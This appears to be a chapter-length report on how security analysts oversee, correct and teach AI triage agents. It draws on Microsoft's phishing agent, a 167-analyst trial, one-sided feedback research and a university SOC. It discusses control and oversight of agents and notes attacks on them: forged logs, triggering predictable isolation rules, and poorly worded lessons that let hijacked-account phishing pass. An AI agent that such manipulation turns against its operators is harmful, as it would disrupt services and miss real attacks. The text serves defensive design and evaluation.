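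An agent trained by reinforcement learning cannot follow a play that it has never learned, but an operator can still limit its actions from outside. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design for satellites. Engineers train several agents before the mission, and the operator picks one. A separate program checks each action the agent chooses against safety limits that the operator has set, and changes any action that would break them. The operator can also override the agent with scripted commands. In one experiment, an agent trained together with its safety checker came to rely on the checker in dangerous situations instead of learning to avoid them, unless the agent lost reward whenever the checker stepped in. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet reported how well operators work with the interface.

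### How much an agent should show

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of agent transparency in 2014, based on Endsley's account of situation awareness. At level 1, the agent shows its current state, its goal and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds its reasons and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. For the payroll server, the levels might look like this:

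- Level 1: "Isolate the payroll server."
- Level 2: The server has contacted an address that belongs to a known attacker, and blocking that address would not remove the malicious program.
- Level 3: Isolation will stop payments for about two hours, and there is a one-in-five chance that the server is clean.

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, explains that more information is not always better, because an operator who followed everything an agent did, and why, would save no effort by using the agent. He suggests using delegation to decide what to show. If an analyst has called a "contain" play with a limit of three machines, the agent can report that it has isolated two, is about to reach the limit, or cannot finish the play, but it need not report every log search.

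### When a person and a machine do better together

Even a well-informed operator may not improve on what the machine would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis used a measure called Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

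$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

A positive value means that the combination did better than the baseline.

| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
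| The same, when the task was to make a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In one set of experiments they cite, people alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

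Triage is a decision task, so these results suggest that an analyst shouldn't have to confirm every verdict. Confirmation is likely to help with tunnel alerts at the university, where analysts know something that the agent doesn't. It may do harm with alerts that the agent already judges better than analysts do, and these will become more common as agents improve. Even where confirmation doesn't improve accuracy, an organisation may want someone to answer for a decision to shut down a server.

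The experiments also tested a narrow kind of interface. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as a delegation interface would. Their average effect was positive (+0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about an analyst who can redirect an agent halfway through an investigation.

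Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence, which seems to contradict the case for transparency. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people saw explanations but never learned the answers, the average $g$ for the person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.31. When they had both, it was +0.30, though the uncertainty interval included zero. No study had varied this feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. If this explanation is right, a SOC that wants analysts to benefit from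 an agent's explanations also has to tell them how their cases turned out.

Thomas O'Neill and three colleagues reviewed a different body of experiments, on people who work in teams with autonomous agents. McNeese explains in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* that a study qualified only if at least one agent had its own role, considerable freedom to act and a goal shared with people who depended on its work. That rules out most experiments in which software only gives advice. The data set for the review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), lists 76 articles. Most examined the characteristics of the agent, the team, the task and the people, or the effects of training and communication. The reviewers found some consistent results but called for research into how these factors lead to good or bad team performance.

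### Tool or teammate

Some researchers object to calling a machine a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to treat even very capable software as a tool, because people remain responsible for what it does. If an agent isolates the wrong server, the SOC is accountable. An analyst who thinks of the agent as a colleague may also trust it more than its record warrants. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teaming, reports that people tend to view AI as subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with another person.

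Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the kind of agreement that people make with one another. They suggested that future agents might join a team only as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and missing nuance. Language models have since become much better at interpreting instructions, but they still cannot take responsibility for an outcome.

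Few SOC agents would qualify as teammates under definitions that include social factors. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) describes teaming as the closest form of collaboration, with social bonds as well as mutual dependence. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) also treats social factors as central and uses research on human teams to identify them.

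The best reply to the objection is that coactive design does not need the word. Whatever the agent is called, the analyst needs to edit the payroll proposal because the agent doesn't know when salaries are due. The choice of word does have one practical consequence, because people don't expect a tool to pay attention to them, whereas Klein's sixth challenge requires an agent to interpret its operator's signals. An agent that could do this might hold back a minor question while the analyst was dealing with an attack.

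### What changes on a network

Much of the research on directing machines involves robots and vehicles, which move through a space that people can picture. In the hose task, Johnson's operator gave 87% of the commands through a three-dimensional view that could be turned to any angle. A network has no natural equivalent of this view. Two servers in the same rack may be unable to exchange any data, while a laptop in another country may be able to reach both with one stolen password. An analyst needs a map of the services that depend on the payroll server to judge whether to isolate it, and a map of which accounts can log in to which machines to judge where the attacker might go next.

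Events on a network can also happen too fast for a person to respond to each one. At DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven automated systems found software flaws, patched their own software and attacked one another's without human help. Johnson's team faced a milder version of this problem. Commands took at least half a second to reach the robot, too long for the operator to help it balance, so the team focused on making the walking software reliable. A cyber agent likewise must work reliably on its own at any step that cannot wait for a person. The operator can direct such steps only by setting limits beforehand and reversing mistakes afterwards.

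An attacker can use the interface to mislead the analyst. They can alter a server's logs so that the display shows a healthy machine. The evidence should therefore come from more than one source. An attacker can also exploit an agent that behaves predictably. If the agent always isolates a server that contacts a certain address, an attacker with access to the payroll server can contact that address from it to make the agent shut payroll down. The analyst needs to know the agent's rules, but the SOC should keep them secret from attackers. It should also cap the number of machines the agent can isolate without approval, in case an attacker works out the rules.

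## Microsoft's triage agent: corrections stored as written lessons

Microsoft sells an agent that can turn an analyst's correction into a standing instruction. The Phishing Triage Agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious and decides whether each one is phishing, a message meant to trick people into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. In most organisations, more than 90% of these reports are false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's Defender blog (cristinadagamah, 2025). Microsoft (2026) later extended the agent to alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, under the name Security Alert Triage Agent.

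When an analyst teaches the agent something, the software saves a short text, which Microsoft calls a lesson, in the agent's memory. Analysts can read the lesson, and an administrator can withdraw it.

### How a correction becomes a lesson

An employee's report of an email creates an alert, which the agent assigns to itself. The agent tags the incident, Defender's file on the case, so analysts can find its work. According to Microsoft, the agent reads the email, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, looks at screenshots and checks for known threats. It closes the alert as a false positive if it classifies the email as harmless, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if the email seems malicious.

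False alarms therefore stay in the queue, where analysts will probably notice them, while missed attacks leave it. Unless a SOC rechecks a sample of closed incidents, most of its corrections will be about false alarms, and those lessons will tend to make the agent dismiss more email.

Suppose an employee reports an invitation to open a shared document, sent through a file-sharing service that the company doesn't use. The agent finds nothing malicious and closes the alert, but an analyst who is checking closed incidents disagrees. Microsoft describes the steps for correcting the agent:

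1. The analyst opens the incident and reads a card with the agent's verdict and the main evidence for it. A separate view shows each step of the investigation as a diagram.
2. The analyst selects "Change classification" and marks the alert as a true positive.
3. In a text box, the analyst explains the change in ordinary language.
4. The analyst chooses whether to teach the agent. Saving at this point changes the classification and records the reason, but the agent will not use the reason in later cases. To go further, the analyst selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent".
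5. The analyst selects "Evaluate feedback". The software rewrites the reason as a lesson, displays it, and checks that it is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback.
6. If the lesson says what the analyst meant, the analyst saves it to the agent's memory.

Each alert allows only one piece of feedback. It can teach the agent only that such emails are phishing or that they are not malicious. An analyst cannot use it to tell the agent to run another search or write a shorter report.

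Feedback can fail the evaluation in step 5 because the agent does not support that type of input or because the stated reason is unrelated to the email under review. It also fails if it contradicts earlier feedback on a similar email. The analyst can then look up the older entry by its identification number and either rewrite the new feedback or have the old entry rejected. The contradiction check compares new feedback only with earlier feedback, so a false lesson passes it if no earlier entry contradicts that lesson.

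When a later email matches a lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence for its verdict. Microsoft's documentation does not specify how close the match must be, or how much weight a lesson gets relative to other evidence, such as a suspicious attachment. An analyst who has read every lesson in memory may therefore still be unable to predict the agent's verdict on the next email.

### A good rule and a hijacked account

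Microsoft's guide to writing feedback pairs good examples with bad ones. One good example is a rule that emails offering shared files "should only come from our authorized provider Contoso.com". (Contoso is a fictional company Microsoft uses in examples.) The bad version ends with "our authorized providers" instead, so the agent has no named provider to compare with the sender's address.

Other bad examples are too broad. The lesson "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" would make the agent flag the holiday calendar that a personnel department sends to all staff. Another would make it accept any email with a positive-sounding subject, so an attacker could get past it by writing "Good news about your bonus".

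The Contoso rule is specific enough for the agent to apply, but it has limits. An attacker could steal the password to a supplier's Contoso account and use it to share a document that links to a fake login page, and the invitation would really come from Contoso.com.

Taken literally, the rule does not apply to this email. It makes file-sharing emails from other senders suspicious without implying that those from Contoso.com are safe. But the two ideas are easy to confuse, and the software, which writes the final wording of the lesson, might produce "File-sharing emails are legitimate if they come from Contoso.com and phishing if they do not". An analyst who skims the preview could miss that the first half of that sentence is an addition.

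The danger is greater when the lesson comes from a false alarm. Suppose the agent flags a genuine invitation from Contoso.com, and the analyst marks it as harmless and writes, "Contoso.com is our authorized provider, so its file-sharing emails are legitimate." This lesson follows Microsoft's advice because it is specific and decisive and describes the email under review, but it applies equally to the attacker's invitation. The agent may still recognise the fake login page when it follows the link, and that finding may outweigh the lesson. Otherwise, the lesson will lead the agent to close the alert.

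A more careful lesson would be that a Contoso.com address meets the company's rule about providers but does not show that a document is safe. This exception is awkward to teach in advance because feedback has to concern the email under review, and a genuine invitation is not an example of a hijacked account. The SOC may have to wait until an employee reports an invitation sent from a hijacked account, or stage such an email as a test.

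The conflict check could help only after someone has noticed the attack. If the analyst then marks the attacker's email as phishing and tries to teach the agent about it, the software may report a conflict with the earlier lesson and so lead the analyst to the rule that was too broad.

### Separating the correction from the rule

A lesson applies to every future email that matches it, so an analyst who knows enough to correct one verdict may not know enough to teach a lesson. For example, a supplier might confirm by telephone that an invitation is genuine, which justifies closing that alert but not trusting the next invitation. If every correction automatically became a lesson, the software would have to infer the rule behind it, and might treat all of the supplier's emails as safe.

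Because the two steps are separate, the analyst can close the alert without endorsing a rule. A mistaken correction then affects only that case, though this may still be serious if the email was a real attack. The preview gives the analyst another chance to stop a bad rule before it applies across the SOC.

Teaching the agent takes extra work. Suppose an analyst corrects 40 verdicts in a month, and teaching a lesson adds four minutes to a correction. Teaching from all 40 would take 160 minutes. If only ten reflect a lasting fact about the company, teaching from those would take 40 minutes, but the analyst would also have to work out which ten they are. Analysts under pressure may save the correction and skip the teaching, and the agent is then likely to repeat the mistake.

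Lessons also need maintenance. The documentation doesn't mention an expiry date, and users can manage feedback only one entry at a time. If the company replaces Contoso with another provider, someone has to find each lesson that mentions Contoso and ask for its removal. Otherwise the agent may treat the new provider's invitations as phishing.

### Who can teach and who can undo

A feedback page lists every correction that came with analyst feedback. Each entry shows the agent's original verdict, the analyst's change and reason, any resulting lesson, the analyst's name, the date and the status.

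| Status | How feedback gets this status | Effect on later emails |
|---|---|---|
| In use | The software converted it into a lesson and stored it | The agent uses it when triaging similar cases |
| Conflict | It contradicts earlier feedback on a similar case | None, until someone resolves the conflict |
| Not in use | The analyst did not choose to teach, the software could not store it, or an administrator rejected it | None; it remains as a record |

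This page partly addresses Klein and colleagues' concern that an agent that adapts to one person becomes less predictable for others. An analyst on the next shift who is puzzled by a verdict can look for a recent lesson on the subject and see who wrote it, but has to think to do so.

To teach the agent, an analyst needs at least the same permissions as the agent, which include reading reported emails and managing alerts, so the person who judges a verdict can see the evidence for it. The documented steps do not require a colleague to approve a lesson before it takes effect. Rejecting a lesson requires the Security Administrator role, which also lets its holder set up, pause or remove the agent.

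Adding a lesson is therefore easier than withdrawing one, which only an administrator can do. This restriction stops analysts from discarding one another's lessons without oversight, but it also delays repairs. An analyst who discovers at 3 a.m. that a lesson is leading the agent to miss real attacks has to correct the affected alerts one by one until an administrator is available. It might be better to let any analyst suspend a lesson immediately and have an administrator decide whether to reject it.

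An administrator who doesn't yet know which lesson is at fault can pause the agent, but that stops all its triage, including the cases it handles well. Removing the agent also deletes all the feedback, including the page that showed why analysts changed certain verdicts, though the history of past incidents remains. A SOC that may need to explain those verdicts should copy the feedback before removing the agent.

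The agent's access has narrowed since May 2026. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a June notice in which Microsoft says the agent now uses a permission to read only emails associated with alerts, instead of one that covered all emails. If the permissions analysts need to teach the agent still follow the agent's own, analysts will also need less access to employees' mail. Microsoft (2026) listed no change to the feedback feature in its own release notes up to mid-June.

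### Alerts that the agent cannot learn from

According to the May 2026 documentation, analysts can store lessons only for alerts about email and collaboration tools. For cloud and account alerts, they can read the agent's explanation and change its verdict. One supported cloud alert warns that someone has run a network-scanning tool. If a company runs such a tool every night to look for weaknesses, the agent may misjudge the alert every night, and the analyst would have to correct each verdict separately.

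The company could write a tuning rule, which automatically closes alerts that match fixed conditions. The agent does not triage alerts closed this way, so if the rule is too broad, an attacker's scan could match it and go unseen by both the agent and the analysts. With a lesson, the agent could still notice that the scan came from the wrong machine or at the wrong time.

This limitation matters more as agents handle a wider range of alerts. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that the Triage Agent in Microsoft Perception, its new platform for teams of security agents, could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. It is unclear whether analysts can teach that agent lessons, or whether lessons from the older agent carry over. If teaching remains limited to email alerts, analysts will be unable to pass on what they know about much of the agent's work.

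Feedback works differently in Microsoft Purview, a data protection product with an agent that triages alerts about employees who may be mishandling company data. In its release notice for the agent, Microsoft (2025) said users could report miscategorized alerts, but the feedback would go to Microsoft and not into the agent's memory. An analyst who expected it to work like the email agent might report the same error repeatedly and wonder why nothing changed. An interface should therefore tell people what will happen to their feedback before they write it.

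### No published evidence that lessons improve accuracy

No published measurement shows that the stored lessons make the agent more accurate. In Microsoft's 2025 announcement, cristinadagamah wrote that the agent becomes more accurate "with every interaction", but gave no figures. The claim also overstates the feature, since the agent learns from a correction only if the analyst chooses to teach it.

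The available figures do not isolate the effect of lessons. When Microsoft released the agent for general use, it reported that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts and improves the accuracy of verdicts by 77%. One hospital network saves more than 200 hours of analysts' time a month, according to Microsoft (2026), but an agent can save time whether or not anyone teaches it. A randomised trial with 167 analysts examined how they used the agent's verdicts.

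The product's dashboard shows how many incidents the agent has handled, how long triage took, and how its verdicts divide between true and false positives. A rise in the share of false positives after an analyst adds a lesson could mean that the agent has learned to recognise harmless email or that it has started to dismiss attacks, so the dashboard doesn't show whether the lesson improved the agent's verdicts.

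To find out, a SOC or Microsoft could have experts determine the right answer for a set of reported emails, then run the agent on them twice, once with its lessons and once without. The emails should be newer than the lessons, because an agent may do well on the cases it learned from but badly on new ones. They should also include invitations from hijacked accounts at approved providers, since an ordinary month's email may contain too few of these to show whether a lesson lets them through.

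## What 167 analysts did with an agent's verdicts

An agent that learns from analysts' corrections needs those corrections to be good, so it matters how well analysts judge its verdicts. Bono (2025) measured this for Microsoft's email agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, and his results match the company's claims of 6.5 times as many malicious alerts and 77% better accuracy. He tested the agent's verdicts and explanations but not its ability to learn from feedback.

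### Three groups, 25 emails each

Bono started with 93 emails picked at random from those Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes for analysts to catch. To simulate a missed attack, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "harmless" and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar but harmless email. An attack that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He simulated ten missed attacks and five false alarms.

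The simulated misses are probably easier to spot than real ones, because the agent had actually detected these attacks. An attack that fools the agent is more likely to fool a person too.

The agent's perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy. An agent that catches 80% of attacks on average would catch all 11 about 9% of the time ($0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$). Bono writes that both precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, and he built that rate into the test. Every analyst received four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, along with one attack the agent had missed and one harmless email it had wrongly flagged.

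The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What analysts saw of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | The five that the agent called malicious came first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | The same as for the Blind group | Its verdicts, explanations and accuracy |

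Bono told the Aware group that the agent was right 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless. These rates were accurate for the group's 25 emails. For each email, analysts could open a folder of screenshots, text, links and cleaned attachments. They then had to choose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back.

Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. Bono ranked them on accuracy and on speed and multiplied the two percentiles. The top tenth received \$85, the next tenth \$70 and the next \$55. Others received \$35 if they made an honest effort and \$15 if they did not. He excluded 13 sets of answers that scored below 40% (three from the Aware group, six from the Blind group and four from the control group) and reports that this did not change the overall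 findings.

### Where the speed came from

Bono measured productivity as the number of attacks an analyst correctly identified per minute. Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so for the Aware group he counted only the emails that the agent had flagged. For the control group he counted the whole queue. The two rates are

$$\rho_{\text{control}} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,T_m + (1-p)\,T_h} \qquad \rho_{\text{aware}} = \frac{\pi\,a}{\pi\,T_t + (1-\pi)\,T_f}$$

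where $p$ is the share of reported emails that are attacks, $c$ the share of attacks that the control group recognised, and $T_m$ and $T_h$ its average times on malicious and harmless emails. For the Aware group, $\pi$ is the agent's precision, $a$ the share of correctly flagged attacks that analysts confirmed, and $T_t$ and $T_f$ their times on true and false alarms. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the improvement.

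| Attacks among reported emails | Agent's precision and recall | Improvement | Share of the gain from closing harmless verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Bono calls the last row the pessimistic case, but Microsoft measured 80% accuracy on large samples, so 5.0 is a better estimate than 6.5 for a company where 12% of reports are attacks.

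Most of the gain comes from analysts reading fewer harmless emails. When 12% of emails are attacks, an analyst without the agent opens more than eight emails for each attack. If the agent is perfect, every email it passes on is an attack. Bono isolated this effect by making the same calculation for the Blind group, which saw emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts. The rest of the gain, between 13% and 22%, came from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations.

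The formula for the Aware group does not include the agent's recall. If the agent closed half of all attacks by mistake, analysts could still identify just as many attacks per minute, because they would spend no time on the ones it had closed. The productivity figure therefore cannot show whether an organisation is better protected.

Bono combined the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. He reported precision ($P$), recall ($R$) and the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either $P$ or $R$ is low.

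| Average score | Control | With a 100% accurate agent | With an 80% accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The F1 score rose by 77% with the perfect agent and by 48% with the less accurate one, mainly because precision improved. Analysts without the agent flagged many harmless emails, which was impossible with the perfect agent because it passed on only attacks.

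Recall fell with the 80% accurate agent, which passed 80% of the attacks to analysts, who confirmed 88% of those ($0.8 \times 0.88 \approx 0.70$). Analysts with under a year's experience tended to recognise more attacks than their seniors, and the Aware group had the fewest of them. After adjusting for this, Bono estimated that recall fell by four percentage points, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.50$), and concluded that the faster work did not reduce protection. The evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion, because a trial this small could easily miss a real fall, and four points is outside the range of plus or minus three that Bono gave as an example of acceptable change.

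### Sceptical of alarms, trusting of reassurance

The Aware group reviewed all 25 emails, including those the product would have closed, so Bono could also see how the agent's verdicts influenced the analysts. The control group judged the same kinds of email without the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Correct answer | What the analyst did | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
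| Malicious | Harmless | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Bono concluded that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. They accepted the agent's false alarms only slightly more often than the control group flagged the same emails unprompted, and the difference was not significant. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they match his totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.)

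The extra time is good evidence that analysts were checking. The comparison of false alarms is weaker evidence, because each analyst saw only one. A rough 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from −13 to +25 points, so the study could have missed a substantial tendency to accept false alarms.

Verdicts of "harmless" had a much clearer effect. Analysts who saw the agent call an attack harmless missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst again saw only one of these errors, but a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result fits the earlier research on automation bias.

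Some of the gap may come from the order of the emails. In the Aware group, the missed attack always came after the five flagged emails, when analysts may have been tired or expecting harmless mail, while in the control group it could come anywhere. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report that rate.

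The pay scheme also rewarded deference. Copying every verdict would have earned 35 of the 40 available points in very little time, while the Aware group averaged about 33, based on the error rates in the table. Even analysts who suspected an email the agent had called harmless often had reason to accept its verdict. Of every 100 emails that the agent called harmless, five were attacks. An analyst who judged as the control group did would suspect about four of those five and 33 of the 95 harmless ones, so a suspicion would be right 11% of the time. Calling a suspicious email malicious would earn 0.44 points on average, and calling it harmless would earn 0.89. Acting on the suspicion would earn more only if catching an attack were worth more than eight times as much as clearing a harmless email. That may well be true in a real SOC, where one stolen password can do far more damage than eight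 unnecessary investigations, so analysts there might defer less.

### The case for closing harmless verdicts unseen

Bono argues from these results that analysts should not review emails the agent judges harmless. Analysts usually agree with those verdicts, so their review adds little protection and takes time they could spend on likely attacks. He believes closing these emails automatically best balances productivity and protection.

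His case is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks and 24 are false alarms. It closes the other 880, of which 24 are attacks. The trial's timings and error rates then give these estimates:

| What analysts read | Time | Attacks they recognise | Harmless emails they flag |
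|---|---|---|---|
| The 120 flagged emails, with the agent's verdicts | 6 hours | 84 of 96 | 13 |
| The 880 closed emails, with the agent's verdicts | 26 hours | 13 of 24 | 120 |
| The 880 closed emails, without the verdicts | 35 hours | 20 of 24 | 300 |

An analyst finds an attack about every four minutes among the flagged emails and every two hours among the closed ones. Reading every closed email would take 26 hours for every 1,000 reports. Few SOCs have that much time to spare, so Bono is probably right that they should not do it.

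His claim that a review adds little protection is less convincing. Thirteen more attacks on top of 84 is a 15% increase. The review in his trial was also weak partly because analysts could see the agent's verdict. When the verdict was hidden, they recognised about 83% of the same kinds of attack, compared with 54% when they could see it, though they also flagged far more harmless emails.

### Errors that nobody sees

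The main objection to automatic closure is that nobody corrects the missed attacks. In the example, analysts would see all 24 false alarms and none of the 24 misses, so every correction would change a verdict from malicious to harmless.

About half of those corrections would also be wrong. At the rates in the trial, analysts would rightly overrule 11 of the 24 false alarms but wrongly overrule about 12 of the 96 real attacks. If the agent learned from every correction, the wrong ones would teach it to dismiss emails that resemble real attacks.

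Analysts in a working SOC may do better than this. The participants did not work for Microsoft, so they didn't know which messages its employees normally receive. They spent about two minutes on each email, while Microsoft estimates that manual triage can take up to 30 minutes per alert. They also completed only one session, so Bono could not observe whether they became better at spotting the agent's errors or more inclined to trust it.

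Machine learning researchers call this problem one-sided feedback. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano studied programs that learn the right answer only for the cases they select (*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, 2020). For instance, a bank has to grant a loan to find out whether the applicant would repay it. The problem also arises in detecting spam and card fraud.

They proved that a program that keeps updating itself on such feedback may never correct some of its errors. Suppose one reported email in ten imitates a voicemail notice and has nothing in common with the others. The program flags any type of email whose estimated danger is above 0.50. The true value for voicemail notices is 0.52, but the first few examples happen to average 0.48. The program stops flagging them, so it gets no more feedback on them, and its estimate stays at 0.48 however many more arrive. The proof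 concerns types of case close to the threshold, where a few unrepresentative examples can put the estimate on the wrong side.

Their solution is to flag a case when the program is unsure about it:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) + \rho\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x} > c$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers describing the case, $\hat{\mu}(x)$ is its estimated danger and $c$ is the threshold. The matrix $A$ summarises the cases whose answers the program already has, so the square root is large when few of them resemble $x$. The number $\rho$ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. If the uncertainty term raises the total for voicemail notices by 0.10, to 0.58, the program flags them again. As answers come in, this term shrinks and the estimate moves towards 0.52. Jiang and colleagues report that this method outperformed several common ones on standard data sets.

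The feedback for Microsoft's agent has the same gap, although the proof does not apply directly to the agent, whose language model already contained a lot of information about phishing before any analyst corrected it. The proof also assumes that the answers are right on average, whereas analysts who share a blind spot would make the same mistake repeatedly.

Some missed attacks will come to light in other ways. An employee may report a second copy, or the attacker may set off another alarm by using a stolen password. Microsoft says the Attack Investigation Agent in its newer Perception platform can examine related activity that raised no alert, so it might trace a break-in back to an email that the triage agent had dismissed. UC Today's *Microsoft Rolls Out New Defender XDR Alert Tuning to Ease SOC Fatigue* describes another safeguard, for alerts closed by Microsoft's tuning rules rather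 than by the agent. The software keeps investigating these alerts in the background and reopens them if it finds new signs of risk.

However, these discoveries tend to come late, and they are more likely when an attack causes visible damage. A missed attack may also expose other employees. According to cristinadagamah, when the agent is running, Defender uses its output to look for similar threats and suggest remedies. If the agent calls an attack harmless, Defender might not run that search, and copies could remain in other inboxes.

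### Random audits of closed emails

A SOC can look for missed attacks by checking a random sample of closed cases. Microsoft keeps a record of the agent's work that analysts can review at any time. In the example, a 5% sample of the 880 closed emails would be 44 emails, with 1.2 attacks among them on average. An analyst who judged them as the control group did would take an hour and three-quarters and find about one attack. Almost three in ten such samples would contain no attacks.

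One sample gives only a rough estimate of how many attacks the agent misses. Even if the analyst makes no mistakes, finding one attack in a sample of 44 emails is consistent with anywhere from one to about 105 attacks among the 880. After ten such samples, with 12 attacks found in 440 emails, the range narrows to between 12 and 42 per 880. Bono notes that large companies can receive thousands of reports a week, so some could collect ten samples within weeks.

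The trial suggests that an audit should hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has answered. With the verdict visible, the same analyst would find an average of 0.65 attacks per sample instead of one. But hiding it would also lead the analyst to suspect about 15 harmless emails, so someone else should confirm a suspicion before it becomes a lesson. This confirmation would also help with flagged emails, where about half of the analysts' corrections would be wrong at the trial's error rates.

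Random checks are not always the best way to improve a learning program. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filters in which randomly checking emails that would otherwise have brought no feedback worked less well than learning only from the feedback that came in anyway. A SOC could use part of its audit to check closed emails unlike any its analysts have judged before, as the uncertainty method would. It should keep those results separate from the random sample, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how many attacks the agent misses.

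Each attack found in a 5% sample of the closed emails represents about 20 in the full set. So when an analyst confirms one, the interface should offer to search the other closed emails for the same sender, link or wording before asking for a lesson. A lesson would affect only future emails, while the rest of the missed attacks may already be in employees' inboxes.

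## A university security team that rewrote its agent's instructions

The analysts in Bono's trial used Microsoft's agent for one session and could not change how it worked. At the university that received the tunnel alerts, analysts used the Companion on real tickets for about three months and could rewrite its instructions at any time. Banstola and colleagues concluded that analysts become more comfortable trusting an agent's output the more they shape it. In their records, analysts accepted most of what the Companion wrote, but the records don't establish that rewriting the instructions was the reason.

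### Researchers who worked as analysts

Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts in the university's SOC during a study of about 14 months. The SOC had two managers, two full-time analysts and, at any time, 10 to 20 student analysts. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, had already described the repetitive lookups that the SOC's analysts did.

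The researchers built the Companion to take over those lookups. They tested it on their own tickets, then offered it to colleagues for the last four months. The managers limited access to more experienced analysts, who were less likely to miss its errors. Analysts could choose whether to use it, but they did so at their own risk because the university had not officially approved it. The language model ran on a computer inside the SOC, which kept sensitive data on the university's network.

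Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of those tickets (42, 39 and 19), so the results mostly come from those three.

### What analysts could see and change

An analyst starts an investigation by entering a ticket number or pasting in an alert. The interface shows each step of the agent's reasoning, each query and each raw result as it arrives, and keeps them afterwards. An analyst who doubts a sentence in the draft report can find the query behind it. The analyst can then respond in several ways:

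- Ask a question, supply a missing fact or request another search.
- Branch the conversation to try a different reading of the evidence, for example that an attacker and not a student opened the tunnel.
- Run the whole investigation again in a new thread, with a different model or system prompt if desired.
- Edit the system prompt.

The system prompt sets the order in which the agent tries its tools, when it should abandon a line of inquiry, and how it lays out the report. Analysts at the university disagreed about all of these. Some checked the reputation of every outside address first, while others started by identifying the machine and skipped the outside checks if the traffic had an ordinary explanation, such as a software update. Each analyst could save several named prompts and pick one for each investigation. Unlike one of Microsoft's stored lessons, a prompt can change how the agent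 investigates and writes as well as its verdict.

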